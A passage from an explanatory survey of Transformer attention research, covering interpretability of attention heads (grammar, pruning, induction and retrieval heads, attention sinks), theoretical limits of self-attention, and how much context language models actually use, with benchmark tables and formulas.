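| Hy-MT3, 30 billion weights | 85.6 | 81.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, no reasoning | 83.7 | 79.2 |
| Hy-MT3, 1.8 billion weights | 70.6 | 70.4 |
| Microsoft Translator | 66.5 | 67.0 |
| iFlytek Translator | 60.3 | 59.2 |

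The ranking of the top systems is unreliable because the two leaders come from the same developers as the first pair of judges, and Tencent was testing its own product. The gap between the strongest language models and the commercial translation services is much harder to attribute to bias, because it was at least 14 points with both sets of judges.

Decoder-only is the dominant layout for such models, though the companies behind the closed ones don't publish full designs. Their lead is weak evidence for the layout, because they also differ from translation engines in size, training data and computation per answer. Reasoning alone raised DeepSeek's score by nearly nine points on the first scale, with no change of layout.

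## What attention heads do with context, 2019–2026

Researchers study attention weights to learn how a model uses the surrounding text, which benchmark scores don't show. Each weight is a number attached to a pair of positions. The 2017 Transformer paper included a few hand-picked examples, and from 2018 researchers began to measure the weights more systematically. They found heads whose weights track grammatical relations, but also that removing many heads from a trained model can do little harm. The weights are harder to interpret than they look, because after the first layer the vector at a position no longer describes only the token there.

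### Heads that follow grammatical relations

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined all 144 attention heads of BERT-base. They treated each head as a classifier that predicts, for each word, the other word receiving the most attention weight. They compared these predictions with the grammatical relations annotated in *Wall Street Journal* sentences. Their baseline always picked the word at a fixed offset, such as the next word, using the best offset for each relation.

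| Relation | Best head (%) | Best fixed offset (%) |
|---|---|---|
| From "the" or "a" to its noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| From a direct object to its verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| From a possessive to its noun | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| From a preposition to its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| From a subject to its verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations | 34.5 | 26.3 |

BERT was pre-trained without grammatical labels, so these heads must have developed because the relations help to predict hidden words. No single head was good at grammar in general. A small classifier that combined all the heads with ordinary word vectors correctly identified the word that each word depends on 77% of the time, so the grammatical information is spread over many heads.

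BERT picks the right verb form about 97% of the time, even with four distracting nouns between the subject and the verb, yet its best head for subjects links them to their verbs only 58.5% of the time. In that head, the subject attends to the verb, but choosing the right verb form requires passing information from the subject to the verb. BERT probably passes the subject's number (singular or plural) to the verb through several heads or in several steps, which no single attention map would show.

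Clark and colleagues also tested coreference, where a word such as "she" refers back to someone mentioned earlier. These links tend to span more text than grammatical ones. One head picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 27% for always choosing the nearest mention and 69% for a system of hand-written rules. The texts had at most 128 tokens, so even the long links spanned only a few sentences.

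### Removing heads

A head can follow direct objects accurately and still make no difference to the output. To find out which heads matter, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, took trained translation models and multiplied the output of each head by a gate $g_i$ between 0 and 1. They continued training with a penalty on open gates:

$$\text{loss} = \text{translation loss} + \lambda \sum_i P(g_i \neq 0)$$

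A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. In practice nearly every gate ended up fully open or fully closed, so the closed heads could be deleted.

The English–Russian model had 48 encoder heads. Pruning all but ten lowered the score by 0.15 BLEU on WMT data, and pruning all but four lowered it by 0.25 on film subtitles. Most of the last heads to be pruned had a recognisable function. Some attended to the previous or next word, some followed a grammatical relation, and one in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence. When few heads remained, some performed two functions.

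In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), Michel, Levy and Neubig removed heads without any further training. In a big English–French Transformer with 96 encoder heads, removing a single head changed BLEU significantly in only eight cases, and in four of those the score went up. A head could look dispensable in this test only because another head did the same work, so they also removed heads cumulatively, starting with the least important. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% before scores noticeably fell, and after that they fell sharply. Voita's group could remove far more, probably because the remaining heads could adapt and because that experiment pruned only the encoder.

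Both groups found cross-attention the hardest to prune. Michel and colleagues could reduce most layers to a single head with little loss, but doing this to cross-attention in the last decoder layer lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points. Multiple heads therefore matter most in cross-attention, which connects the source to the target and was used in translation models before self-attention.

Heads that can be pruned after training still seem to help a model find good specialised heads during training. When Voita and colleagues trained a model from scratch with only the 26 heads that one pruned model had kept, it scored 28.41 BLEU, compared with 28.90 for the pruned model. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), a theoretical study, uses an artificial task with a known number of hidden features and finds that roughly one head per feature is enough. With eight heads and three features,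 about five heads were redundant. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) argues that separate heads are useful because they reduce interference between different relations that share the same vectors, provided that each head's queries and keys don't become too short.

### Encoders with fixed attention

Many useful heads attend mainly to neighbouring words, so a designer could write those patterns in by hand. Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, did this for seven of the eight heads in every encoder layer. Three of them put all their weight on the current, previous or next token. The other four spread it over a longer stretch according to a fixed formula. For example, the head for earlier context covers tokens up to two places before the current one, and gives position $j$, counted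 from 0, a weight proportional to $(j+1)^3$. For the sixth token in any sentence, the first four tokens therefore get weights of 0.01, 0.08, 0.27 and 0.64.

The table gives BLEU scores. The German models in the first two columns had 2.9 million training pairs.

| Encoder heads in each layer | EN–DE | DE–EN | DE–EN, 11.5 million pairs | Vietnamese–EN, 133,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 learned | 25.02 | 30.99 | 34.10 | 26.15 |
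| 7 fixed, 1 learned | 24.63 | 30.61 | 33.50 | 29.16 |
| 8 fixed | 24.64 | 30.56 | – | 28.97 |
| 1 learned | 23.87 | 30.17 | 32.91 | 25.03 |

The fixed attention patterns lowered BLEU by about half a point when training data was plentiful but raised it by three points when data was scarce, presumably because the model no longer had to learn that neighbouring words matter. When Raganato and colleagues disabled one fixed head at a time, BLEU fell most when they disabled the previous-word head in the German models and the earlier-context head in the Vietnamese ones.

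They also ran Sennrich's test of German subject-verb agreement. With a six-layer decoder, the model with seven fixed encoder heads and one learned head was as accurate as the fully learned model at every distance between subject and verb, even after they switched off the learned head. So a translation model can get long-distance agreement right without content-based self-attention in the encoder. But the decoder still had all its learned attention and could look up the subject in the source directly.

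The learned head helped with ambiguous words. On a German–English test of word senses, accuracy was 83.1% with eight learned heads, 83.4% with one, and 81.6% with that one disabled. The model without it also did worse on sentences of almost every length. This fits earlier evidence from Tang and Müller's group that self-attention helps more with meaning than with agreement, although the effect is small here too.

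### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers often presented attention weights as the reason for a model's decision, using a heatmap over the input words. Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*. Their main model was an LSTM that reads a text in both directions, followed by a single attention layer that averages its states. In one negative film review, the most heavily weighted word was "waste", a plausible reason for the model's decision. But they could move the weight to "was" and the model's output stayed at 0.01, where 1 means positive. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

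Jain and Wallace also ranked the words by how strongly the output responded to small changes in each one, and compared this ranking with the attention weights. On a correlation scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the LSTM averaged about 0.37 for film reviews. A simpler model that processed every word separately reached about 0.65. They suspected that the LSTM's structure explained its lower correlation, because each of its states may hold information from any word in the review, while a heatmap assigns that state's whole weight to one word.

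Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but not the experiment with altered weights. Film reviews in this dataset average 179 words, and the model outputs only one number for each, so probably more than one set of weights would give the right sum. Jain and Wallace had also chosen new weights separately for each review instead of taking them from a trained model.

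Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models to make the same predictions as an original model with attention weights as different as possible. This worked on film reviews, where such a model had an F1 score of 0.905, about the same as the original's 0.902. They then gave each set of weights to a simple network that sees one word at a time. It scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the altered ones. The original weights evidently contained information about which words matter, and the altered ones didn't.

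Anyone interpreting attention weights ought to check whether the model needs them, because there is little point in asking what the weights explain if it hardly does. On a news classification task, replacing the learned weights with equal ones lowered the score only from 0.964 to 0.960.

The two sides disagreed partly about what "explanation" means. Attention weights can provide a plausible account of why a reader might reach the same decision, but even Wiegreffe and Pinter thought their results should make researchers cautious about treating the weights as a faithful account of what caused the output. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that other methods are designed to measure the influence of input words, and asks why researchers who want a faithful account should prefer attention. According to the 2023 survey *Explainability for Large Language Models*, the debate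 was unlikely to end soon.

### A weight on a token is not a weight on a word

Both papers studied one attention layer on top of an LSTM. A Transformer stacks many attention layers, and each one mixes the vectors again. Suppose "bank" takes in information from "river" in the first layer. A head in the fourth layer that attends to "bank" may then be using that information, even though its attention map shows no weight on "river".

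Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how much BERT mixes information from different tokens into each vector. They calculated how much each vector would respond to a small change in each input token and expressed this as a share of the total. After the first layer, the input token at a given position accounted for a median of 30.6% of the vector there. The figure fell to 14.4% after six layers and 10.7% after twelve. In the last two layers, some other token contributed more than the original one at 30% of positions.

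A simple linear transformation, followed by a search for the most similar input vector in the sentence, still recovered the original token for 93% of the final vectors. A position in the last layer therefore mostly represents its own word, but a head that attends to it also receives a good deal of other information. For this reason, *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) traces each head's output back to the input tokens instead of stopping at the layer below.

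Brunner and colleagues proved that different attention weights can give exactly the same output. For example, if a head's values are single numbers and three tokens have values 0, 1 and 2, the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) both give an average of 1. Such alternatives exist whenever the text has at least two more tokens than each value has numbers. BERT's values each have 64 numbers, so this applies to any text of 66 tokens or more. The queries and keys still determine which weights the model uses. But some differences between weights have no effect on anything later in the model, and a picture of the weights doesn't show which ones.

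Their measurements also show that, on average, a token's closest neighbours contributed most to its vector in every layer, while tokens more than ten places away gained influence in the upper layers. BERT's design gives neighbours no special treatment, so the model learned this pattern from text. The test passages averaged only 58 tokens, so the measurements don't cover distances of thousands of tokens.

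Cross-attention weights can make a model seem to ignore context that the encoder has already mixed into a word's vector. Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2018), in *An Analysis of Attention Mechanisms*, studied the translation of ambiguous nouns such as "Schlange" (snake or queue). They found that the decoder attended less to context words when translating such a noun, although they had expected it to attend more. The Transformer's cross-attention put an average weight of 0.74 on an ambiguous noun itself, compared with 0.69 for nouns in general and 0.57 for all words. The model still chose a correct translation at least 82% of the time. Tang and colleagues concluded that the encoder had already put the context into the noun's vector.

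### Induction heads

The induction head is the clearest case in which researchers know how attention carries information across a text. It continues repeated patterns. If the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the head makes B more likely as the next token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues discovered it in small models made only of attention layers (*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, 2021).

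This takes two heads in different layers. Take the sequence A B C D A, where the letters stand for arbitrary tokens. A head in the first layer attends to the previous token and copies information about it into the current position:

| Position | Token | Information added about the previous token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none |
| 2 | B | A |
| 3 | C | B |
| 4 | D | C |
| 5 | A | D |

In the second layer, the induction head at position 5 forms a query from the token there, A. Its keys come from the last column, so the query matches position 2, where the added information is "A". The value at position 2 carries the token B, and the head uses it to raise the probability that B comes next. If the matching key scores 5 and the other four score 0, position 2 gets 97% of the weight.

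A single layer couldn't do this, because the key for B would contain nothing about the token before it. The attention map shows A attending to B because B's vector has picked up information about A. Without knowing this, the map is puzzling, since the two tokens have nothing in common.

This procedure works however far apart the two A's are and whatever A and B mean, so it also works for names and made-up words that never occurred in training. An induction head would produce the behaviour that Al-Rfou's group saw in 2018, when their character model completed an invented name that had appeared 434 characters earlier.

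Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, asked whether induction heads also explain why language models predict better as they read more of a text. They compared the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th in 34 Transformers at many stages of training. In every model with more than one layer, this difference grew suddenly early in training, at the same time as induction heads formed. When they altered the architecture to change when induction heads could form, the timing of the improvement changed to match. Removing the heads from small models eliminated much of the benefit of context.

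Olsson and colleagues suggested that similar heads in large models complete looser patterns, where the earlier A and B only resemble the current ones. This could account for much of what a model learns from examples in a prompt. They noted that their evidence was causal for small models but mostly correlational for large ones, where other changes at the same point in training might be responsible. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the causal evidence to somewhat larger models. It reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance on artificial sequences when their induction heads were removed. A 3-billion-weight model did badly but remained above chance, and removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

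Induction heads also show that a Transformer must learn to use the connections attention provides. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a simplified Transformer on a minimal version of the task. The training time needed for an induction head to appear grew with the square of the context length. Doubling the context therefore made training take about four times as long, even though the path between the two positions was equally short.

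### Retrieval heads and attention sinks

Finding a fact in a long document usually involves more than matching a repeated token. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the heads responsible. They hid a sentence in a long text, asked the model about it, and recorded which heads put their largest weight on the token the model was about to copy. If a head did this for six tokens of a ten-token sentence, its retrieval score was 0.6.

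In all the model families tested, fewer than 5% of the heads scored high enough to count as retrieval heads. Disabling these heads made the models miss the hidden sentence or make up an answer, while disabling random other heads had little effect. Retrieval heads are the best evidence that large models use attention to carry specific information over thousands of tokens.

Many attention heads put most of their weight on tokens that carry no useful content. Clark and colleagues found that over half the attention in BERT's layers 6 to 10 went to the separator token, which would get about 1/64 if the weights were equal. For instance, the head that links direct objects to verbs attended mostly to the separator when the current word wasn't a noun. Changing the weight on the separator hardly affected BERT's output. Clark and colleagues took these results to mean that a head attends to the separator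 when its function doesn't apply. Softmax weights always add up to one, so the head still has to put its weight somewhere.

In decoder-only models, the first token usually has this role. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named such tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They ran a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a long text and kept the keys and values of only the latest 1,024 tokens. As soon as the first tokens dropped out, perplexity rose to over 5,000. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 brought it down to 5.40. Replacing those four with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered. A large attention weight on the first token therefore doesn't mean that the opening of the text influenced the answer.

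Designers can change the softmax so that a head doesn't have to attend strongly to any token. One method, often called softmax-1, adds 1 to the softmax's denominator, which allows all the weights to be close to zero at once. In the artificial task used in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, ordinary heads that had no relevant token to find attended to irrelevant ones and added noise, and softmax-1 reduced this. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in 2025, add a learned number to the denominator for a similar purpose.

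### Why a head attends to a particular position

An attention map gives the size of a weight but not the reason for it. The reason lies in the match between a query and a key, and researchers at Anthropic proposed a way to take this match apart in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). They first describe the vector at each position as a sum of features, which are directions that tend to have an interpretable meaning, such as "this token is a surname". If the vector at the attending position is a sum of features $a_m$ and the vector at the other position is a sum of features $b_n$, the attention score is also a sum, with one term for each pair:

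$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_m\sum_n (W^Q a_m)\cdot(W^K b_n)$$

In the induction example, a large term for the pair "this token is A" and "the previous token was A" would explain why the head attends to B. The method therefore accounts for mixing, which a plain attention map does not show.

A feature-based explanation of an attention head depends on how well the features describe the model's vectors, and whatever they leave out remains unexplained. A large model also has thousands of interacting heads. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* cites recent work in which a head's effect depended on the context, so an explanation that holds for one prompt may not hold for another.

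### Dilution in long texts

Even a head that has learned the right match can lose it in a long text. Suppose one relevant key has a score of $s$ and the other $n-1$ keys have scores of 0. The relevant key gets a weight of

$$w = \frac{e^s}{e^s + n - 1}$$

Solving for $s$ gives the score it needs for a given weight:

$$s = \ln(n-1) + \ln\frac{w}{1-w}$$

| Number of keys | Weight with a score of 5 | Score needed for a weight of 0.60 |
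|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 7.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 9.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 11.9 |

With 100,000 keys, the irrelevant ones together receive 99.85% of the attention weight, although each has a far lower score than the relevant one. For the relevant key to keep the same share of the weight, its score must rise by about 2.3 with every tenfold increase in length. These scores are calculated after dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, so for queries and keys of 64 numbers, the dot product itself would have to rise from 40 to about 95.

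Real scores aren't all zero. If the irrelevant scores vary randomly around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the relevant key needs a score of about 12.4 instead of 11.9, because exponentiation gives the higher irrelevant scores more weight. Only the differences between scores matter, so training can also push the irrelevant scores down, but training on short texts doesn't require such large differences. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, call the effect softmax crowding and list it among the reasons models use less context than they can take in.

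One remedy, based on the logarithm in the formula, is to multiply all scores by a factor that grows with $\ln n$. A score of 5 with 100 keys then becomes 12.5 with 100,000, which gives a weight of 0.73 instead of 0.0015. Chiang and Cholak (2022) found in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* that this kind of scaling helped small Transformers handle strings longer than those in training. Meta's Llama 4 models (2025) include a similar adjustment.

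### Formal limits and intermediate steps

The best-known proof of a limit on self-attention also relies on dilution. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2020) considered PARITY, the problem of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. PARITY is an extreme case of long-range dependency because changing any one symbol reverses the answer.

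If all attention scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, no position in a string of $n$ symbols can receive a weight above $e^{2B}/n$. With $B=5$ and a million symbols, the limit is about 0.022. Changing one symbol therefore has only a small effect on the vectors at other positions. This remains true through any fixed number of layers if small changes in the input to the rest of the network cause only small changes in its output. As the string grows, the model's outputs before and after one symbol is flipped become nearly equal. One answer should be "odd" and the other "even", so the model can't be confident in both.

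Hahn proved a stronger result for hard attention, in which each head puts all its weight on the highest-scoring position. Such a Transformer with a fixed number of layers and heads can't solve PARITY, or check whether two kinds of brackets are properly nested, for inputs of every length.

Chiang and Cholak showed that these results depend heavily on their assumptions. They built a Transformer with ordinary softmax attention that gives the right answer to PARITY at every length, by a margin that shrinks as the string grows. This is consistent with Hahn's theorem, which limits the model's confidence and not its accuracy. They then used layer normalisation to magnify the margin, which made the model as confident as they liked. Hahn's proof does not rule this out because it assumed that no component could magnify small differences without limit.

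A later result by Merrill and Sabharwal, in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), is more general and covers layer normalisation. They assumed a fixed number of layers and numbers whose precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Such a Transformer can compute only what a certain class of shallow circuits can, and these circuits perform many operations in parallel but few in sequence. They can compute PARITY but probably can't track five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps, though this depends on a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. A recurrent network can do so in principle, by updating the order after each swap. The parallel design that made Transformers fast to train therefore also limits how many dependent steps they can take in one pass.

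The limit applies to a single pass through the layers. A model that writes out intermediate steps makes a new pass for every token, and each pass can use the results of earlier ones. For the string 1 0 1 1, it can write the running parity, 1 1 0 1, and the last digit is the answer. At each step, the model needs only the digit it has just written and the next symbol of the input. It still has to find that symbol, so its attention must still be sharply focused when the string is long.

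In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a Transformer gains from writing intermediate steps before its answer. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, they add little. If it grows in proportion to the length, a Transformer can track anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can. If it grows as some power of the length, a Transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The theorems establish that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

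## How much of the context models use, 2018–2026

Retrieval heads can carry a fact across thousands of tokens, but we can't infer from this how often a model needs distant text to predict ordinary words. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once, and its effective context is how far back text still measurably changes or improves its output. Researchers measure effective context by shortening, shuffling or replacing the earlier text and checking how much worse the predictions become. Context windows have grown about 2,000-fold since 2018. Effective context has grown more slowly, and measurements of it vary widely with the words and tasks tested.

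### The effective context of an LSTM

Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, trained LSTM language models on Penn Treebank news articles and on a small Wikipedia dataset. At test time, they gave each model only the last $n$ tokens and compared its perplexity with its perplexity when given all the preceding text. The difference fell to 1% when $n$ was about 150 for news and 250 for Wikipedia. Changing the model's size or training settings changed its perplexity but not these context lengths.

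The average was about 200 tokens of context, but the amount varied widely between words. Common words gained almost nothing from text more than 50 tokens back, and determiners such as "the" depended only on the last ten tokens. Rare words still benefited from text more than 200 tokens away.

Khandelwal and colleagues then altered the text without shortening it. Shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back had no effect on the loss, but replacing it with random text from the training set did. The LSTM was therefore using which words had occurred far back but not their order, roughly a sense of the topic. It also didn't copy distant words. When a word had last appeared more than 50 tokens earlier, replacing that occurrence with a different word didn't affect the prediction.

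The models were not trained on shuffled text, so some of the drop in performance after the changes may come from unfamiliar input rather than lost information. The findings that a change had no effect are therefore more reliable.

*Multi-scale Transformer Language Models* (2020) reports a similar experiment with Transformers that could take in 512 tokens. Shuffling the first 256 tokens hardly affected predictions more than 50 tokens further on, even though attention linked those positions directly instead of carrying distant words through hundreds of updates, as an LSTM must.

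### Transformer-XL

Early Transformer language models processed text in separate segments, with no information passing from one to the next. In a 512-token segment, the first token has no context, the last has 511 tokens of context, and the average is about 256. Al-Rfou's group gave every prediction a full window by moving the segment forward one token at a time, which was slow.

*Transformer-XL* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) stored the vectors each layer had computed for the previous segment and let the next segment attend to them. Each layer can reach back one more segment, so twelve layers with 128-token segments could in theory pass information across about 1,500 tokens. Reusing the stored vectors also made evaluation up to 1,874 times as fast as recomputing the window for each token.

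They also proposed a new measure of effective context, because Khandelwal's is hard to apply across models. A model that already predicts well from a short context has less room to improve with a longer one. Dai and colleagues therefore compared a group of models against a shared baseline. Let $\ell_i(c,t)$ be model $i$'s loss on token $t$ with $c$ tokens of context, and let $b(c,t)$ be the lowest such loss of any model in the group. With a longer context $c'$, the relative loss is

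$$f_i(c,c') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}} \min\big(b(c,t),\ \ell_i(c',t)\big)$$

A longer context therefore counts only where it beats the best short-context prediction in the group. The set $\mathcal{T}$ can include all tokens or only those with the highest baseline loss. The context grows in steps until another step lowers perplexity by less than 1%.

| Model | Effective context, hardest 10% of tokens | Effective context, all tokens |
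|---|---|---|
| *First group* | | |
| Transformer-XL, 151 million weights | 900 | 700 |
| QRNN, a faster recurrent design | 500 | 300 |
| LSTM | 400 | 200 |
| *Second group* | | |
| Transformer-XL, 128 million weights | 700 | 500 |
| Same, without stored segments | 300 | 300 |
| Plain Transformer | 128 | 128 |

The plain Transformer had less than a third of the LSTM's effective context on hard tokens. This is weaker evidence against the claim about long-range dependencies than it looks, because the Transformer had trained on segments of 128 tokens and was using as much context as its training had covered. The two models were also in different groups and so had different baselines. Attention can't reach text outside a fixed window, while an LSTM's state has no fixed cut-off. The result therefore shows that a fixed window can cancel the benefit of short paths, but not that an LSTM makes better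 use of the same 128 tokens.

Some of Transformer-XL's improvement came from nearby text. Dai and colleagues also trained it on a dataset whose sentences are in random order, so distant text was no help. Using the stored segments still lowered perplexity from 27.1 to 25.2, because tokens at the start of a segment now had context. A model with a longer memory can therefore score better without learning any long-range dependencies.

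### What distant text contributes

By 2021, a few models could take in 8,192 tokens. Sun, Krishna and colleagues tested one of these, the Routing Transformer, on books published before 1919 in *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (2021). Most of the model's layers attend only to nearby tokens, but the top two also group tokens by content and let each token attend to earlier members of its group at any distance. Sun and colleagues measured how well the model predicted 220,000 tokens near the end of long passages, varying how much of the preceding text it received.

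Average perplexity stopped improving once the context reached about 2,000 tokens. Shuffling the text beyond that point, or replacing it with text from another book, hardly changed the average. But the model kept getting better at predicting the roughly 22,000 test tokens that had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier, as its context grew to 8,000 tokens. Predictions for novels and other continuous books also improved with up to about 5,000 tokens of context.

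In one simple case, the model clearly used a single distant word, predicting the heading "Chapter V" partly from "Chapter IV", which was 2,300 tokens earlier. When Sun and colleagues changed the earlier heading to "Chapter V", the loss on the next "V" rose by more than 10, which means its probability fell by a factor of over 20,000.

The model was worse with longer stretches of text. If an exact copy of a passage had appeared within the last 512 tokens, the model predicted the repeat very well, but a copy more than 2,000 tokens back didn't help, nor did context beyond that distance help it pick the true continuation of a passage from six candidates. Since only two of its 22 layers could attend directly to distant text, a model with full attention might have done better. *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) reports that a model combining attention with a recurrent state sometimes made accurate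 predictions using information from more than 60,000 tokens earlier.

To separate lost information from strange input, O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, trained a new model for each way of altering the text. All of them had GPT-2's architecture and learned from Wikipedia. Let $L_{\text{full}}$ be the loss with 512 extra tokens of earlier text, $L_{\text{none}}$ the loss without them, and $L_{\text{altered}}$ the loss when those tokens are altered. The share of usable information that the alteration removes is

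$$\frac{L_{\text{altered}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

If the loss were 3.00 with no extra text, 2.96 with the extra text intact and 2.98 with it altered, the alteration would have removed half the information. The table gives the share removed for predictions in the first 256 tokens after the altered text and in the next 256.

| Change to the earlier 512 tokens | First 256 tokens (%) | Next 256 tokens (%) |
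|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all the words | 41 | 84 |
| Shuffle three-word groups across the whole text | 31 | 50 |
| Shuffle words inside three-word groups | 14 | 41 |
| Shuffle whole sentences | 17 | 14 |
| Replace with the 512 tokens before them | 55 | 69 |

Word order matters even in distant text. In O'Connor and Andreas's experiments, shuffling the words within each sentence removed 55% of the usable information at the longer distance, although they summarise their results as showing that even drastic changes such as this one remove less than 15%. Keeping the topic the same isn't enough either, because replacing the text with an earlier part of the same article removed over half of the information.

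These results are more consistent with the earlier ones than they appear. Extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4%, so losing even most of the extra information raises perplexity only slightly on average. O'Connor and Andreas also deleted everything except nouns, and at the longer distance the model predicted slightly better from the nouns than from the full text. Deleting words can't add information, so the model must have had trouble extracting what was useful from the full text.

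### From 512 tokens to a million

GPT and BERT accepted up to 512 tokens, GPT-2 accepted up to 1,024, and by 2024 some open models accepted 128,000. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists context windows of 200,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5, 256,000 for Kimi K2.6 and 1.05 million for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol's window could hold all of *War and Peace*, which is about 753,000 tokens.

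The first obstacle to long windows was memory. With 512 tokens, an attention head computes about 262,000 scores. With a million tokens, it computes a trillion, which would fill two terabytes at two bytes each. FlashAttention (2022) works through the scores in blocks and never stores the full table, though computation still grows with the square of the length. Flynn and Ragni (2026), in *Beyond the Utterance*, used FlashAttention to train speech recognition models on hour-long recordings with a single GPU.

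Handling positions was a harder problem. Vaswani and colleagues had hoped that sinusoidal position vectors would work beyond the lengths seen in training, because moving $k$ places rotates the vector in the same way from any starting position. This property guarantees that there are weights that respond only to distance, but training might not find them, since weights that respond to absolute positions may fit short texts equally well.

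The slower sine and cosine pairs also take on values new to the model in texts longer than those used in training. Of the 256 pairs in the original model, 133 need more than 512 tokens to complete a turn. In 512-token training texts, the slowest pair turns by only 3 degrees, but by position 10,000 it has turned by 59 degrees. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, models with absolute positions gained nothing from attending further back at test time than in training.

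Transformer-XL couldn't use absolute positions for another reason. Google Research's *Transformer-XL*, a blog post about the model, gives the example of two four-token segments. Put together, their positions are 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 3, so the model can't tell the first token of the old segment from the first token of the new one. Peter Shaw, Jakob Uszkoreit and Ashish Vaswani had already used relative positions for translation in 2018, and Dai and colleagues developed their own version. It adds no position vector to the word vectors. The distance between a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$ enters the attention score itself:

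$$A_{ij} = q_i\cdot W_E x_j \;+\; q_i\cdot W_R r_{i-j} \;+\; u\cdot W_E x_j \;+\; v\cdot W_R r_{i-j}$$

Here $q_i$ is the query, $x_j$ is the vector of the other token, $r_{i-j}$ is a sinusoidal encoding of the distance, and the matrices $W$ and vectors $u$ and $v$ are learned. The first term matches content. The second lets a query favour a particular distance, as when a verb attends to the word just before it. The third favours some tokens whatever the query is, and the fourth favours some distances whatever the words are. A model trained on segments of 128 tokens kept improving as its attention reached back to about 500 tokens, though its perplexity fell only from 27.02 to 26.77.

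Rotary encoding, which many later language models use, gets relative distance with less machinery. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. With $R_m$ for the rotation at position $m$, the dot product is

$$(R_m q)\cdot(R_n k) = q^{\top}R_{n-m}\,k$$

so only the difference between the positions affects the score. Suppose a query and a key are both (1, 0) and the rotation is 0.1 radians per token. Their dot product is $\cos 0.3 \approx 0.955$ when they are at positions 5 and 2, and it is the same at positions 1,005 and 1,002.

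A model with rotary encoding still needs training at long distances, because a distance of 100,000 tokens produces combinations of angles that don't occur in short texts. Designers therefore often slow the rotation by raising the base, a number that affects the speed of each pair and is usually 10,000. A pair in the middle of the range turns once every 628 tokens with that base and once every 6,283 with a base of one million. Flynn and Ragni used a base of 1.5 million in their main experiments and suggest that a higher base may help by weakening the preference for nearby tokens.

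Another method, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between tokens. A penalty of 1/256 per token cuts the weight of a key 1,000 tokens away by a factor of about 50 relative to an adjacent key. This keeps a model stable on longer inputs partly by making distant tokens matter less, so a model can accept a longer text without using all of it. According to *Extended Mind Transformers* (2024), both ALiBi and rotary encoding let models handle somewhat longer inputs without further training, but very long inputs still require it.

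Even long training texts contain relatively few pairs of tokens that are far apart. An 8,192-token text has 8,191 pairs of neighbouring tokens but only 192 pairs that are 8,000 tokens apart, and most documents are much shorter. Mohsin and colleagues list this scarcity among the reasons that models' effective context is shorter than their context window, along with softmax dilution and position signals that weaken with distance. Developers respond by training models further on long documents.

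Models trained on more varied data benefit from more context than the models of 2021 did. Flynn and Ragni cite work on larger language models whose perplexity improved with context up to about 10,000 tokens, and up to 100,000 for Code Llama, a model trained on program code. Their own speech models gained more from long context on recordings unlike the training data than on recordings similar to it.

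### Finding facts and combining them

People often use long context windows to ask questions about a document. Perplexity doesn't measure how well a model answers them, so researchers developed tests that do. The simplest, "needle in a haystack", checks whether a model can find a sentence hidden in a long text. Wu's group used this kind of test to identify retrieval heads.

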